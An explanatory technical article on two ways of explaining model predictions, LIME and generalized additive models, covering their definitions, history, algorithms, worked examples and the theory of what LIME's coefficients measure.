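# Explaining black-box predictions with LIME and generalized additive models

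## What a black-box predictor is and two ways to explain one

LIME and generalized additive models are two methods for explaining the predictions of a model. LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, approximates an existing model's behaviour around a single case. A generalized additive model, or GAM, is itself a predictive model, simple enough in form that a person can see what each input contributes to a prediction. Researchers use both mainly on tables of data where each row is a patient, a loan or a batch of concrete, and each column records one fact about it.

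Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, a primer for clinical researchers, work with a table of this kind. They took 1,189 patient records from five hospital systems and trained a random forest, a model that pools the outputs of many decision trees, to predict heart disease from 11 columns such as age, cholesterol and type of chest pain. For one patient, number 22, the forest's risk score came out about 0.19 below the average patient's on a scale from 0 to 1. Why? A doctor who put that question to a colleague would expect to hear about symptoms and test results. With the forest, someone could trace Patient 22 through every tree and write down every threshold along the way, and the resulting pages would be complete and of no use to anybody. (The example is about explanation and not about medicine: Padmanabhan and colleagues kept no patients back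 for testing, so how well the forest would do on new patients is unknown.)

### The terms

A *black-box predictor* is a trained model that people can query for outputs but whose computation they cannot follow. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) write in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that a model can be a black box because it is too complicated for any human to understand or because it is proprietary. The heart-disease forest is too complicated to understand. COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a person will offend again and informs bail, parole and sentencing decisions across the United States, is secret, regardless of how complex it is. Outsiders may be unable even to query a secret model and may have only a file of scores it has already issued.

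A *feature* is one of the model's inputs, such as age. A *local explanation* explains one prediction, such as why Patient 22 got a particular score. A *global explanation* describes how the model behaves across all the cases it is meant for, such as how predicted risk changes with age across patients. A feature can matter a lot globally but hardly at all for a given patient, or the reverse.

A *surrogate* is a simple model that imitates a black box, for instance a short decision tree that reproduces most of a neural network's classifications. In engineering, the word means a fast stand-in for a slow simulation, and Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* that such a surrogate may be just as opaque as the simulation. Here a surrogate is always a model a person can read.

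*Fidelity* is how closely a surrogate's outputs match the black box's outputs on a stated set of inputs. It is easily confused with accuracy, which compares outputs with the truth. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, a mid-1990s paper by Craven and Shavlik, reports both measures for a program that queries a neural network and grows a decision tree to match its answers. On data from 303 heart patients in Cleveland, the tree classified 81.8% of test cases correctly and matched the network on 94.1%. These figures imply that the tree and network gave the same wrong answer on at least 12% of the cases, which is consistent with high fidelity because a faithful surrogate has to reproduce the original's mistakes. Fidelity also depends on which inputs are tested, because a surrogate can match the forest very well on patients who resemble Patient 22 and badly on everyone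 else.

The remaining terms belong to additive models. When a GAM predicts a yes-or-no outcome it works in *log-odds*. If p is the predicted probability, the log-odds are log(p/(1−p)), which comes to 0 when p is 0.5, about 1.4 when p is 0.8 and about −1.4 when p is 0.2. Probabilities are awkward things to add up, because a patient already at 0.9 has no room for another 0.2. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, and any sum of them converts back into a legitimate probability. The model is then

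$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n),$$

where β₀ is a constant, the x's are the features, and each f is a curve that gives one feature's contribution at each of its values. Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012), in *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*, call these curves *shape functions*. If the outcome is a quantity, the left-hand side can simply be the predicted quantity. In one of their examples, which predicts the strength of concrete from its age and ingredients, the curve for cement is nearly a straight line and the curves for water and age bend.

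An *interaction* is a case where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another, as when high cholesterol adds more to predicted risk at one age than at another. The formula above cannot represent interactions in log-odds, because its cholesterol curve depends only on cholesterol. Even so, the same change in cholesterol can raise two patients' probabilities by different amounts. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.5 to about 0.73, but raises a probability of 0.9 only to about 0.96. Where interactions in log-odds matter, an analyst can add functions of selected pairs of features, which makes the model a *GA2M*. A heat map can display each pair function, much as a graph displays the curve for a single feature.

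### Three uses that are easy to confuse

Suppose that a hospital already runs the random forest on its heart patients, and that an analyst there wants reasons.

The analyst might apply LIME to Patient 22. LIME runs the forest on many altered copies of the patient's record and fits a small linear model to the forest's predictions, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. In Padmanabhan and colleagues' explanation, a flat ST slope, a reading from the electrocardiogram, has a weight of +0.19, the absence of chest pain during exercise has −0.13, and the type of chest pain has −0.02. Two other measurements have smaller weights. This linear model is a *local surrogate*, which describes the forest's behaviour near one record. The forest still makes the hospital's predictions, and the analyst will need to fit a new surrogate for Patient 23.

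The analyst could instead replace the forest with a GAM trained on the patients' recorded diagnoses, which would leave no black box to explain. The GAM's prediction for Patient 22 is a constant plus eleven curve readings, and those twelve numbers are both the explanation and the calculation. Writers on the subject call such a model *interpretable* or *glass-box*, and call an explanation of an existing opaque model *post-hoc*. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) describes post-hoc explanation as "an estimate" and glass-box explanation as "an identity."

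The analyst can also combine the two approaches by keeping the forest in use and training a GAM on its risk scores for the whole patient population, instead of on the diagnoses. Training a simple model on another model's outputs is called *distillation*, and the resulting GAM is a *global surrogate*. Its curves approximate how the forest responds to each feature across all patients. A surrogate should be judged by its fidelity to the forest, rather than by how often it is right about heart disease, which is the test for a GAM that replaces the forest.

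The replacement GAM and the surrogate GAM can use the same software, patients and eleven features, and differ only in the column they are trained to predict. Their graphs will look alike, but the graphs of a GAM trained on the true labels describe only that GAM. Its age curve shows how it uses age. The forest may use age quite differently and still predict heart disease about as well, because in most tables several columns carry overlapping information and two good models need not use the same ones.

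*Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) describes a case in which the mix-up would have mattered. The Chicago Police Department had released arrest data with a score for each person's risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. The data had 16 features, and the department said its score used eight of them. Tan and colleagues fitted one additive model to the scores and another to the actual outcomes. The score model gave no importance to the eight features the department said it had left out. The outcome model did give importance to those features, which included race and sex. Anyone who mistook the outcome model for an explanation of the police score would have reported that the score depended on race, even though that model was not fitted to the score.

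Training the surrogate on the black box's outputs removes that error, but the surrogate is still a separate model with its own computation. Rudin and colleagues say the news organization ProPublica overlooked this difference when it investigated COMPAS. It found that race was important in an approximation of the score and inferred that race was important in the score itself. Even if a model never sees race, an approximation can match its outputs by using race as a proxy for features the model does see.

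### From the 1980s to 2016

GAMs predate LIME by thirty years and were not developed with black boxes in mind. Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, started from the standard regression models of the time, which give each feature a single coefficient. In a logistic regression of that kind, an extra year of age adds the same amount to the log-odds at 30 as at 80. Hastie and Tibshirani replaced each coefficient with a smooth function estimated from the data, and they applied the method to yes-or-no outcomes and survival times. The method appealed to statisticians because they could find a curved relationship without guessing its form beforehand.

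The wish to explain opaque models arose among people who trained neural networks. Craven and Shavlik came from this group. Their program already relied only on querying the network, so in principle it could have explained any other opaque classifier too.

Machine-learning researchers revived GAMs in 2012, when Lou and colleagues compared ways of fitting them on a dozen datasets and tried small decision trees in place of the statisticians' smooth curves. They placed GAMs between linear models, which are easy to read, and what they called full-complexity models, such as random forests, in which every feature may interact with every other. A year later Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, added the pair terms that make a GA2M. Caruana, Koch and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, applied the approach to pneumonia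 risk and hospital readmission. Later variants include the *explainable boosting machine* (EBM), which builds its shape functions from many small boosted trees, and the neural additive model, which uses a small neural network for each feature.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), using the example of a model that diagnoses flu. The doctor sees a short list in which sneezing and headache count for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counts against it, and can then use medical knowledge of flu to accept or reject the prediction. Ribeiro et al. wanted a method that would work on any classifier, existing or future, so LIME does not use the model's internals. It also describes the model near a single case rather than as a whole. They thought a simple description that holds everywhere was still out of reach for complex models, but one that holds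 near a single case might be achievable. Using a GAM as a global surrogate instead assumes that a simple description of the whole model is achievable.

### Why both remain in use on tables

In a table, each column usually means something on its own, unlike a pixel in a photograph. LIME and GAMs both explain predictions column by column, LIME with a short list of weights and GAMs with a set of curves, so their explanations are only as useful as the columns are meaningful to the reader. A doctor, for example, can dispute the weight or curve given to cholesterol. Hospitals, lenders and courts keep much of their data in tables, and Rudin and colleagues recommend GAMs in particular for large sets of medical records with many continuous measurements.

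LIME needs only a model it can query and a case to explain, so it suits people who have inherited or bought a model. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) counted 21,343 papers that had cited the original LIME paper by January 2025. Citations are weak evidence of use, but plenty of clinical papers do use LIME. In *Machine Learning and Explainable AI for Breast Cancer Patient Prioritization*, for example, LIME lists the features that moved individual patients toward a low-risk or medium-risk group. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* includes similar lists for two heart patients' predicted risk of atrial fibrillation.

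In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners about their use of explanation methods. Of the 34 who had used post-hoc methods, 24 had used feature attribution, the class that includes LIME. The most common reasons for choosing a method were that it was easy to implement or well documented (18 people) and that it was popular (16). Only three people mentioned compliance with regulations as a goal, far fewer than named trust, debugging or understanding patterns in data. Of all 43, 18 had used inherently interpretable models, which include GAMs, decision trees and other readable forms. The sample is small, and people who like explanations were perhaps more likely to answer, so the figures are better evidence of motives than of how widely each method is used.

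Research on both methods continues. *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026), a paper about language models, still lists LIME among the best-known ways to explain a single prediction from tabular data. *FlagGAM* (2026) builds a new kind of GAM from rules for practitioners who need predictions they can audit, and *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) examines how GAMs with pair terms behave on data unlike their training data.

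## How LIME explains a single prediction

The five weights that LIME gave for Patient 22 are the coefficients of a local surrogate, which LIME fits using a method close to textbook regression. Most of what is distinctive about LIME happens before this fit, when it makes the altered copies of the record and sets how much each one counts.

### The objective

Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of a black box's prediction on an input x as

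$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g).$$

The expression "arg min" means that LIME should choose the model g, from a family G of readable models, that makes the sum on the right smallest. G might contain linear models or short decision trees. The black box is f. When it is a classifier, f(x) is the probability of one class, so explaining three classes requires three explanations. The function π_x gives less weight to perturbed samples that differ more from x. The loss 𝓛 measures how badly g reproduces f's outputs on the weighted samples, so a low loss means high fidelity near x. Ω(g) measures how complicated g is, for instance by the depth of a tree or the number of nonzero weights in a linear model.

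The black box takes input in its original form, such as a grid of pixels or a long list of numbers standing for words, but the surrogate g takes a string of zeros and ones, with one digit for each interpretable feature. The digit is 1 if the feature is as it was in x and 0 if LIME has removed or changed it, so the string for x is all ones. LIME can therefore explain a text classifier in terms of words even if the classifier never handles words directly.

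For linear explanations, Ribeiro and colleagues fill in the loss and the weights like this:

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z,\,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Each perturbed sample has two forms, the string z′ that goes into g and the rebuilt input z that goes into f. D is a distance and σ is the kernel width. A sample identical to x has weight 1, one at distance σ has weight 0.37, and one at distance 2σ has weight 0.02. Ω(g) is zero if g has at most K nonzero weights and infinite if it has more.

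With this Ω, the objective does not trade fidelity against simplicity, although it appears to. Molnar (2025) notes in the textbook chapter *LIME* that the method in practice minimises only the loss, and the user fixes the complexity beforehand by choosing K.

### The algorithm

To explain one prediction, LIME goes through these steps:

1. Divide the input into interpretable features, such as the distinct words of a review.
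2. Make N perturbed samples by switching off random subsets of those features.
3. Rebuild each sample in the form the black box takes, and record the black box's output.
4. Give each sample the weight exp(−D²/σ²).
5. Select K features with the Lasso.
6. Fit a linear model to the recorded outputs by weighted least squares, using only those K features.
7. Show the K coefficients, for instance as a bar chart or as highlighted words.

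The Lasso in step 5 is a linear regression with a penalty on the total absolute size of the coefficients. A heavy enough penalty makes every coefficient zero. As LIME lowers the penalty, features get nonzero coefficients a few at a time, and LIME stops when it has K of them. It then discards these coefficients, because the penalty has shrunk them, and refits the regression on the chosen features without the penalty. This is a shortcut, because finding the best K features for certain would require trying every combination, and there are almost three trillion ways to choose 10 image patches out of 84.

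The software now differs from the 2016 method. According to the LIME library's documentation, when K is 6 or less, the default is to add features one at a time, choosing the one that most improves the fit at each step. For larger K, the library fits all the features at once and keeps those with the largest coefficients. The final fit is a ridge regression, which adds a mild penalty on the squared coefficients. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) found virtually no difference between ridge regression and least squares with 5,000 samples and the default penalty of 1. They saw the coefficients shrink only when they raised the penalty to 1,000.

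### A two-word example

Suppose that a black box scores film reviews, that f is the probability that a review is positive, and that the review to explain is "not good". The interpretable features are the two words. Counting the original, only four copies are possible, so all of them can go into the fit once. (A review with 20 distinct words has more than a million possible copies. LIME therefore draws a random sample of them, and a second run can give slightly different weights.)

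Here, each deleted word halves a copy's weight. The kernel above does this if D² is the number of deleted words and σ is about 1.2. The last two columns of the table show the result of the fit.

| Copy | "not" | "good" | Black box f | Weight | Linear model g | f − g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not good" | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.178 | −0.078 |
| "not" | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.244 | +0.156 |
| "good" | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.744 | +0.156 |
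| (empty) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.811 | −0.311 |

The linear model has an intercept b₀, a coefficient b₁ for "not" and a coefficient b₂ for "good". Weighted least squares chooses the three numbers that minimise

$$(0.1 - b_0 - b_1 - b_2)^2 + 0.5\,(0.4 - b_0 - b_1)^2 + 0.5\,(0.9 - b_0 - b_2)^2 + 0.25\,(0.5 - b_0)^2.$$

These weights make the solution easy to find by hand because the two words are uncorrelated in the weighted sample. Copies with "good" hold two thirds of the weight both among the copies with "not" (1 out of 1.5) and among those without it (0.5 out of 0.75). Each coefficient is therefore the difference between two weighted averages. With "not", f averages (1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4)/1.5 = 0.2. Without it, f averages (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5)/0.75 = 0.767. The coefficient of "not" is therefore −0.567. The same calculation for "good" gives 0.367 − 0.433 = −0.067. An intercept of 0.811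 makes the average prediction match the average output.

So LIME's explanation is "not" −0.567 and "good" −0.067. For the full review, the linear model predicts 0.178 where the black box gives 0.1.

The weight for "good" is negative even though the black box rates "good" alone at 0.9. Adding the word to an empty review raises the score by 0.4, but adding it to "not" lowers the score by 0.3. A linear model gives each word only one coefficient, so it averages the two effects. The effect beside "not" gets two thirds of the weight because those copies are closer to the original: ⅔ × (−0.3) + ⅓ × 0.4 = −0.067. This is an interaction in the sense of the previous section, and no choice of coefficients would remove the error. If all four copies had counted equally, the coefficients would have been −0.45 for "not" and +0.05 for "good", and the explanation would have listed "good" as evidence for a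 positive review.

The library returns two numbers that help an analyst notice such a problem. One is the linear model's prediction for the explained input, here 0.178, which the analyst can compare with the true output of 0.1. The other is R², the share of the weighted variation in f that g reproduces, which is about 0.75 in this example. Unlike the additive models of the previous section, LIME adds its terms on the scale of probabilities rather than log-odds. This makes the weights easier to read, but the linear model's predictions can fall below 0 or above 1.

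### Text and images

For a text, LIME's features are the distinct words of the document. To create each perturbed sample, the software draws a number between 1 and the count of distinct words, picks that many words at random, and deletes every occurrence of them (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*). If "good" appears ten times in a review and is picked, all ten occurrences are deleted. Each number is equally likely to be drawn, so some samples are nearly complete and others nearly empty.

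For text, LIME uses the cosine distance between the sample's string and the string of ones. This distance depends only on the share of words deleted. At the default kernel width, a sample's weight is 0.98 if it has lost a tenth of its words, 0.50 if it has lost half, and 0.02 if it has lost nine tenths. The software divides D² by 2σ², whereas the 2016 paper divides it by σ². The library makes 5,000 samples by default.

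Deleting words breaks the grammar, which is harmless if the classifier only counts words. For classifiers that depend on word order, the library has a setting that treats each position in the text as its own feature and replaces a deleted word with a placeholder. Either way, LIME can only give weights to words in the document, so if a review scored badly because it lacked any praise, the explanation could not show that.

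In Molnar's spam example, the black box is a deep decision tree trained on YouTube comments, and the comment to explain is "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)". In the five perturbed samples that Molnar prints, the predicted probability of spam is 0.99 when "channel!" is present and 0.17 when it is missing, regardless of the other words. LIME therefore gives "channel!" a large positive weight and the other words shown a weight of zero.

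Ribeiro and colleagues used the text version of LIME on a classifier that distinguished newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's explanation of one prediction included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. This raised a suspicion about the classifier, which they confirmed by checking the training data. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

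Images need an extra step because a single pixel means nothing to a reader and changing one rarely affects the prediction. LIME first divides the picture into *superpixels*, connected patches of similar colour. The default method, quickshift, groups pixels by colour and position. Quickshift divides an example picture in *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) into 84 patches, and around a hundred is typical. Ribeiro and colleagues greyed out the patches they switched off. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) report in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* that the software now fills each one with its own average colour by default, or with a fixed colour such as black if the user prefers.

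The software also samples image patches differently from words, switching each patch off independently with probability ½. The samples it treats as near the original image therefore usually have about half of it hidden. In a picture of 84 patches, nearly all samples lack between 33 and 51 of them, and most have similar weights, between about 0.3 and 0.7. The software draws 1,000 samples by default, and the usual display highlights the five patches with the largest positive coefficients.

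In the 2016 paper's main image example, Google's Inception network gave a photograph a probability of 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador". The guitar was acoustic. LIME highlighted the fretboard as evidence for "electric guitar", and acoustic guitars also have one, so the error was understandable.

How the image is cut into patches and how the patches are filled both affect the explanation. If a patch is nearly one colour, filling it with its average changes almost nothing, so its coefficient can be close to zero even though the patch matters to the prediction, as Garreau and Mardaoui point out. In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) replaced quickshift, the default way of cutting, with three others and found that the highlighted regions varied strongly. When they compared the regions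 with areas that a person had marked as relevant, quickshift's regions matched least. That comparison tests whether LIME's regions look right to a human rather than their fidelity, since the network may rely on something a human would not mark.

Patches cannot explain some model behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so no list of present and absent patches can express the reason.

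### Tables

LIME switches off a feature in a table by giving it a different value, because a patient's age can't be deleted the way a word can. It needs some data, normally the training set, to determine which values are plausible.

Garreau and von Luxburg describe LIME's default procedure for numerical columns. LIME cuts each column at its quartiles into four bins, each with a quarter of the data. To make a perturbed sample, it picks a bin at random for each column and draws a new value from a bell curve with that bin's mean and spread, cut off at the bin's edges. The black box receives the new value, while the linear model receives only a 1 if the value lies in the same bin as the patient's and a 0 otherwise. For columns that hold categories, such as type of chest pain, LIME draws a category according to its frequency in the data and records a 1 if it matches the patient's.

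In a text, the weight of "good" compares the word's presence with its absence. In a table, a weight such as "age between 47 and 54: +0.05" compares being in that range with being in any of the other three age ranges, whether younger or older. If risk rises steadily with age, patients in the middle ranges may get a weight near zero even though the black box uses age heavily.

Because LIME redraws every column separately, it ignores correlations. It can combine an age of 75 with the maximum heart rate of a 25-year-old and treat the black box's output for this nonexistent patient like any other. LIME also redraws the patient's values instead of changing them slightly. Each numerical value has a one in four chance of staying in its bin, so with eleven such columns the average sample keeps fewer than three of the patient's bins, and only about one sample in four million keeps all eleven. Two patients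 whose values fall in the same bins get the same sampling scheme.

By default, LIME draws samples around the middle of the data instead of around the case being explained, though the library has an option to centre them on that case. Molnar calls the default problematic, but notes that widely spread samples are more likely to produce different predictions, which the linear model needs to learn anything.

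The kernel therefore has to make the explanation local. For tables, D² is the number of columns whose bin has changed, and the default kernel width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. With those settings, a sample that differs from the patient in every column still has a weight of 0.41, compared with 1 for the patient's own record. The default table version is therefore only weakly local, although it gives more weight to samples that resemble the patient.

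### Choosing which explanations to show

Someone could form a view of the whole model by reading the explanations of many cases, but would soon tire of it. Ribeiro and colleagues use B for the number of explanations a person is willing to read, and propose a procedure, *submodular pick*, to choose them.

It begins by explaining every candidate case. The results go into a table W with one row for each case and one column for each feature, where W_ij is the absolute size of feature j's weight in the explanation of case i. Each feature then gets an overall importance,

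$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}},$$

which is high for features that matter in many explanations. The coverage of a set V of cases is the total importance of all features that appear in at least one of their explanations:

$$c(V, W, I) = \sum_j \mathbb{1}\bigl[\text{some case } i \text{ in } V \text{ has } W_{ij} > 0\bigr]\; I_j.$$

A feature counts once, no matter how many of the chosen explanations contain it. Submodular pick looks for the set of at most B cases with the highest coverage.

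For example, an online shop might receive four messages whose explanations have nonzero weights all equal to 1. The explanations of messages 1 and 2 both contain "refund" and "broken", message 3's contains "refund" and "late", and message 4's contains "thanks" and "gift". "Refund" appears in three explanations, so its importance is √3, or 1.73. The importance of "broken" is 1.41, and that of each other word is 1. If the reader has time for two explanations, the procedure picks message 1 first, with a coverage of 3.15. Message 2 would then add nothing, message 3 would add only "late", and message 4 would add two new words, so the procedure picks message 4 second.

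Adding one case at a time, always the one that increases coverage most, is a *greedy* method. It may miss the best set, but nobody knows a method that finds the best set quickly for every large collection. The loss is limited because coverage is *submodular*, which means that a case never adds more to a large set than it would have added to a smaller set inside it, since the large set may already cover some of its features. Submodular pick is named after this property.

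The greedy method reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best coverage possible with B cases. At any step, adding all B cases from the best possible set to the greedy set would close the whole gap in coverage between the two sets, so at least one of those cases must close at least 1/B of the gap by itself. The greedy choice closes at least as much. After B choices, the remaining gap is therefore at most (1 − 1/B)^B of the best coverage, which is always less than 1/e, or about 0.37.

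This guarantee applies only to coverage. A feature counts as covered whether its weight is tiny or large, and if the explanations have low fidelity, a varied selection of them will too. Each column must also mean the same thing in every row. This holds when the columns are words, but not when they are image patches, because the third patch of one photograph is unrelated to the third patch of another. Ribeiro and colleagues left the image case to later work.

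They tested the procedure in a simulation before trying it on people. They planted ten features that were informative in the training and validation data but useless in the test data, then trained pairs of random forests whose accuracy differed by at most 0.1% on validation data but by at least 5% on test data. A program simulated the user. It distrusted every planted feature in the explanations it received and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on those features. Over 800 runs, the program chose the better forest more often when submodular pick selected the cases than when they were selected at random, especially when it received only a few explanations. The simulated user was idealised, though, because it always recognised planted features.

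### Cost

LIME's running time depends on the number of samples and on how long the black box takes to process each one, not on how much data the black box was trained on. In 2016, using 5,000 samples to explain one prediction of a forest with 1,000 trees took under 3 seconds on a laptop, while explaining one prediction of the Inception network took about 10 minutes. Those times are out of date, but running time still depends on the same two factors, and Knab and colleagues still list efficiency among the five main issues that later versions of LIME try to fix.

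Submodular pick multiplies the number of queries to the black box, because it has to explain all the candidates before choosing among them. By default, the library explains 1,000 randomly chosen cases to show five. For tabular data, with 5,000 samples per case, that takes five million queries.

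## What LIME's coefficients measure

LIME gave Patient 22's flat ST slope a weight of +0.19. The forest's score runs from 0 to 1, so this looks like nineteen points of extra risk, but we need to know what that risk is being compared with. In the two-word review, each weight was the black box's average output on copies that kept the word, minus its average output on copies without it. Garreau and von Luxburg proved a theorem implying that weights for numerical columns in a table mean much the same thing, for practically any black box.

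### The value the coefficients settle on

Although LIME's coefficients vary slightly from run to run, Garreau and von Luxburg showed that with enough samples they settle on fixed values, and they found a formula for those values. The theorem applies to LIME's default table settings, except that it leaves out feature selection and the mild ridge penalty. It also requires that the black box's outputs be bounded and that the explained input lie within the range of the training data. Rearranged, the formula for column j is

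$$\beta_j = \mathbb{E}_\pi[f \mid x_j \text{ in the explained bin}] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[f \mid x_j \text{ in another bin}],$$

where the explained bin is the one that holds the explained input's value. 𝔼_π is the average output over perturbed samples, with each sample counted according to its kernel weight.

The formula is this simple because LIME draws every column separately and weights each sample by a product of one factor for each changed column. This keeps the on/off features uncorrelated in the weighted samples, so each coefficient is a difference between two averages, as in the two-word review.

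The proof guarantees the result only for a very large number of samples, and the number required grows with at least the seventh power of the number of columns. Far fewer are enough in practice. In experiments with 10 and 20 columns, coefficients from 5,000 samples clustered around the theoretical values.

If the kernel is very wide, every sample has a weight of almost 1 and the averages become ordinary ones. With p bins, the formula is then

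$$\beta_j = \frac{p}{p-1}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}[f \mid x_j \text{ in the explained bin}] - \mathbb{E}[f]\Bigr).$$

The factor p/(p−1) appears because the overall average 𝔼[f] includes the samples inside the bin. They make up 1/p of the total, so the overall average lies 1/p of the way from the outside average to the inside average. The difference in brackets is therefore (p−1)/p of the gap between the inside and outside averages, and multiplying by p/(p−1) gives the full gap.

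In this limit, the coefficient for age depends only on the patient's age range. Two 50-year-olds get the same weight for age even if one is healthy and the other gravely ill. A plot of the coefficient against the four age ranges would be a curve with four steps, showing how the black box responds to age on average. Such a curve is closer to a GAM's shape function than to a description of one patient. This remains roughly true under LIME's default settings because the default kernel is only weakly local for tabular data.

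### Two models small enough to check

Suppose LIME uses its usual four bins and the black box outputs 1 when feature A is in its top quartile and 0 otherwise. The overall average output is 1/4. For an input in the top quartile, the average inside the bin is 1, so A's coefficient is 4/3 × (1 − 1/4) = 1. For any other input, the average inside the bin is 0, so the coefficient is 4/3 × (0 − 1/4) = −1/3. Both coefficients are sensible because each compares the input's quartile with the other three. The second is −1/3 because the black box outputs 1 in one of those three quartiles.

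Suppose the black box outputs 1 when exactly one of two features, A and B, is above its median, and 0 otherwise. The overall average is 1/2. If A stays in any one bin, B is still above its median half the time, so the average remains 1/2 and A's coefficient is 4/3 × 0 = 0. The same is true of B, so LIME gives both features a coefficient of zero even though the model depends only on them.

The default kernel does little to make LIME's coefficients reflect local behavior. When both features are above their medians, the output is 0. Moving only A to one of its other three bins at random would change the output to 1 two times in three, so a strictly local comparison would give A a weight of −2/3. With eleven columns and the default kernel width, A's coefficient is about −0.014, which is smaller than the typical sampling error of about 0.016 with 5,000 samples.

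An analyst can still detect the failure because the linear model predicts about 0.5 where the black box gives 0, and its R² is close to zero. Someone who looks only at the bar chart would see two short bars and conclude that A and B don't matter.

### Where the coefficients behave well

If the black box is linear, with slope λ_j for column j, LIME's coefficient for that column is λ_j times a difference between two means:

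$$\beta_j = \lambda_j \times \bigl(\text{mean of } x_j \text{ in the explained bin} - \text{average of its means in the other bins}\bigr).$$

LIME's coefficient is thus proportional to the model's own, and under the default weights it does not depend on the kernel width at all.

Garreau and von Luxburg also proved that, for any bounded black box, a feature the black box never uses gets a coefficient of 0, apart from sampling noise. They checked this on a wine-quality model that ignored six of its columns, and all six had coefficients near zero. But a coefficient of 0 does not prove that the black box ignores the feature, as the either-or model shows.

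If a black box is the sum of two models, its LIME coefficients are the sums of theirs, so the explanation of a random forest is the average of the explanations of its trees. It follows that a change to the black box can change the explanation only slightly if the change is small everywhere that perturbed samples can land. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) point out in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* that two models that agree on all realistic inputs can still get different explanations if they disagree on unrealistic ones.

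### Where they go wrong

The multiplier in the linear formula depends on where the bins are. Suppose a feature's values are spread evenly between −10 and 10. The four bins then have means of −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. An input with the value 1 is in the third bin, where the multiplier is 2.5 − (−0.83) = 3.3. At −1 the multiplier is −3.3. The coefficient therefore changes sign as the input crosses zero, although the model's slope is the same on both sides. The coefficient stays the same between bin edges, because two inputs in the same bins get the same explanation.

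With five bins, the middle bin has a mean of 0, and so do the other four combined, so the multiplier for an input in the middle bin is 0 whatever the slope. Garreau and von Luxburg tested this on a linear model with ten columns. The coefficients were clearly different from zero with four bins, but all ten were close to zero with five.

The kernel width can also make a coefficient vanish. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) showed this in *Explaining the Explainer*, an earlier analysis of a modified LIME whose weights depended on the distance between actual values instead of on how many bins had changed. For the black box 10x₁ − 10x₂, the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1 with a kernel width of 1, but the second coefficient disappeared when the width was 0.53.

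This happens because the kernel concentrates the weight around a point between the explained input and the centre of the data. If that point falls in the middle of the explained bin, the feature has the same weighted average inside the bin as outside. The default weights rule this out for linear models but not for others. As the kernel width grew, a coefficient changed sign in one wine-quality model, as did the coefficient of "good" in the two-word review.

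Decision trees pose a different problem, because LIME can give a feature a nonzero coefficient even when changing that feature alone would not change the output. A tree divides the table into boxes and gives each box one output. LIME's explanations add, so the tree's explanation is a weighted sum of its boxes' explanations. For example, a single box might output 1 if A and B are both in their top quartiles and 0 otherwise. For an input with A in its top quartile and B in its bottom one, the output is 0 and would stay 0 whatever the value of A. With a very wide kernel, LIME nevertheless gives A a coefficient of 4/3 × (1/4 − 1/16) = +1/4. This correctly describes A's effect averaged over all values of B, but it is misleading for this input. Garreau and von Luxburg call such results artefacts. They found them less visible in tables with many columns, where an input seldom lines up with a given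 box.

The linear model's prediction generally differs from the black box's output at the explained input, and more samples do not remove the error. The earlier analysis established this for linear black boxes. The default version has the same defect because its linear model receives only the bin. If the black box returns the value of the evenly spread feature above, LIME's linear model predicts 7.5 for inputs of both 9 and 5.1.

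Removing the bins does not guarantee a good local fit either. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) fitted logistic regressions without bins to a small neural network's outputs around 50 points where the network gave two classes similar probabilities. The mean squared difference between the regressions' probabilities and the network's was 0.1094 within a distance of 0.3 from the point and 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood, which correspond to typical errors of about 0.33 and 0.23. Only about 4% of the samples were within 0.3 of the point, so the rest largely determined the fit. These points are a hard case because a classifier's output tends to change quickly around them, but people are also likely to question predictions there.

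### Text and images

With a wide kernel, the formula for images is the same as the one for tables with p = 2, because LIME switches each patch off with probability ½. A patch's coefficient is then twice the difference between the average output with the patch present and the overall average output.

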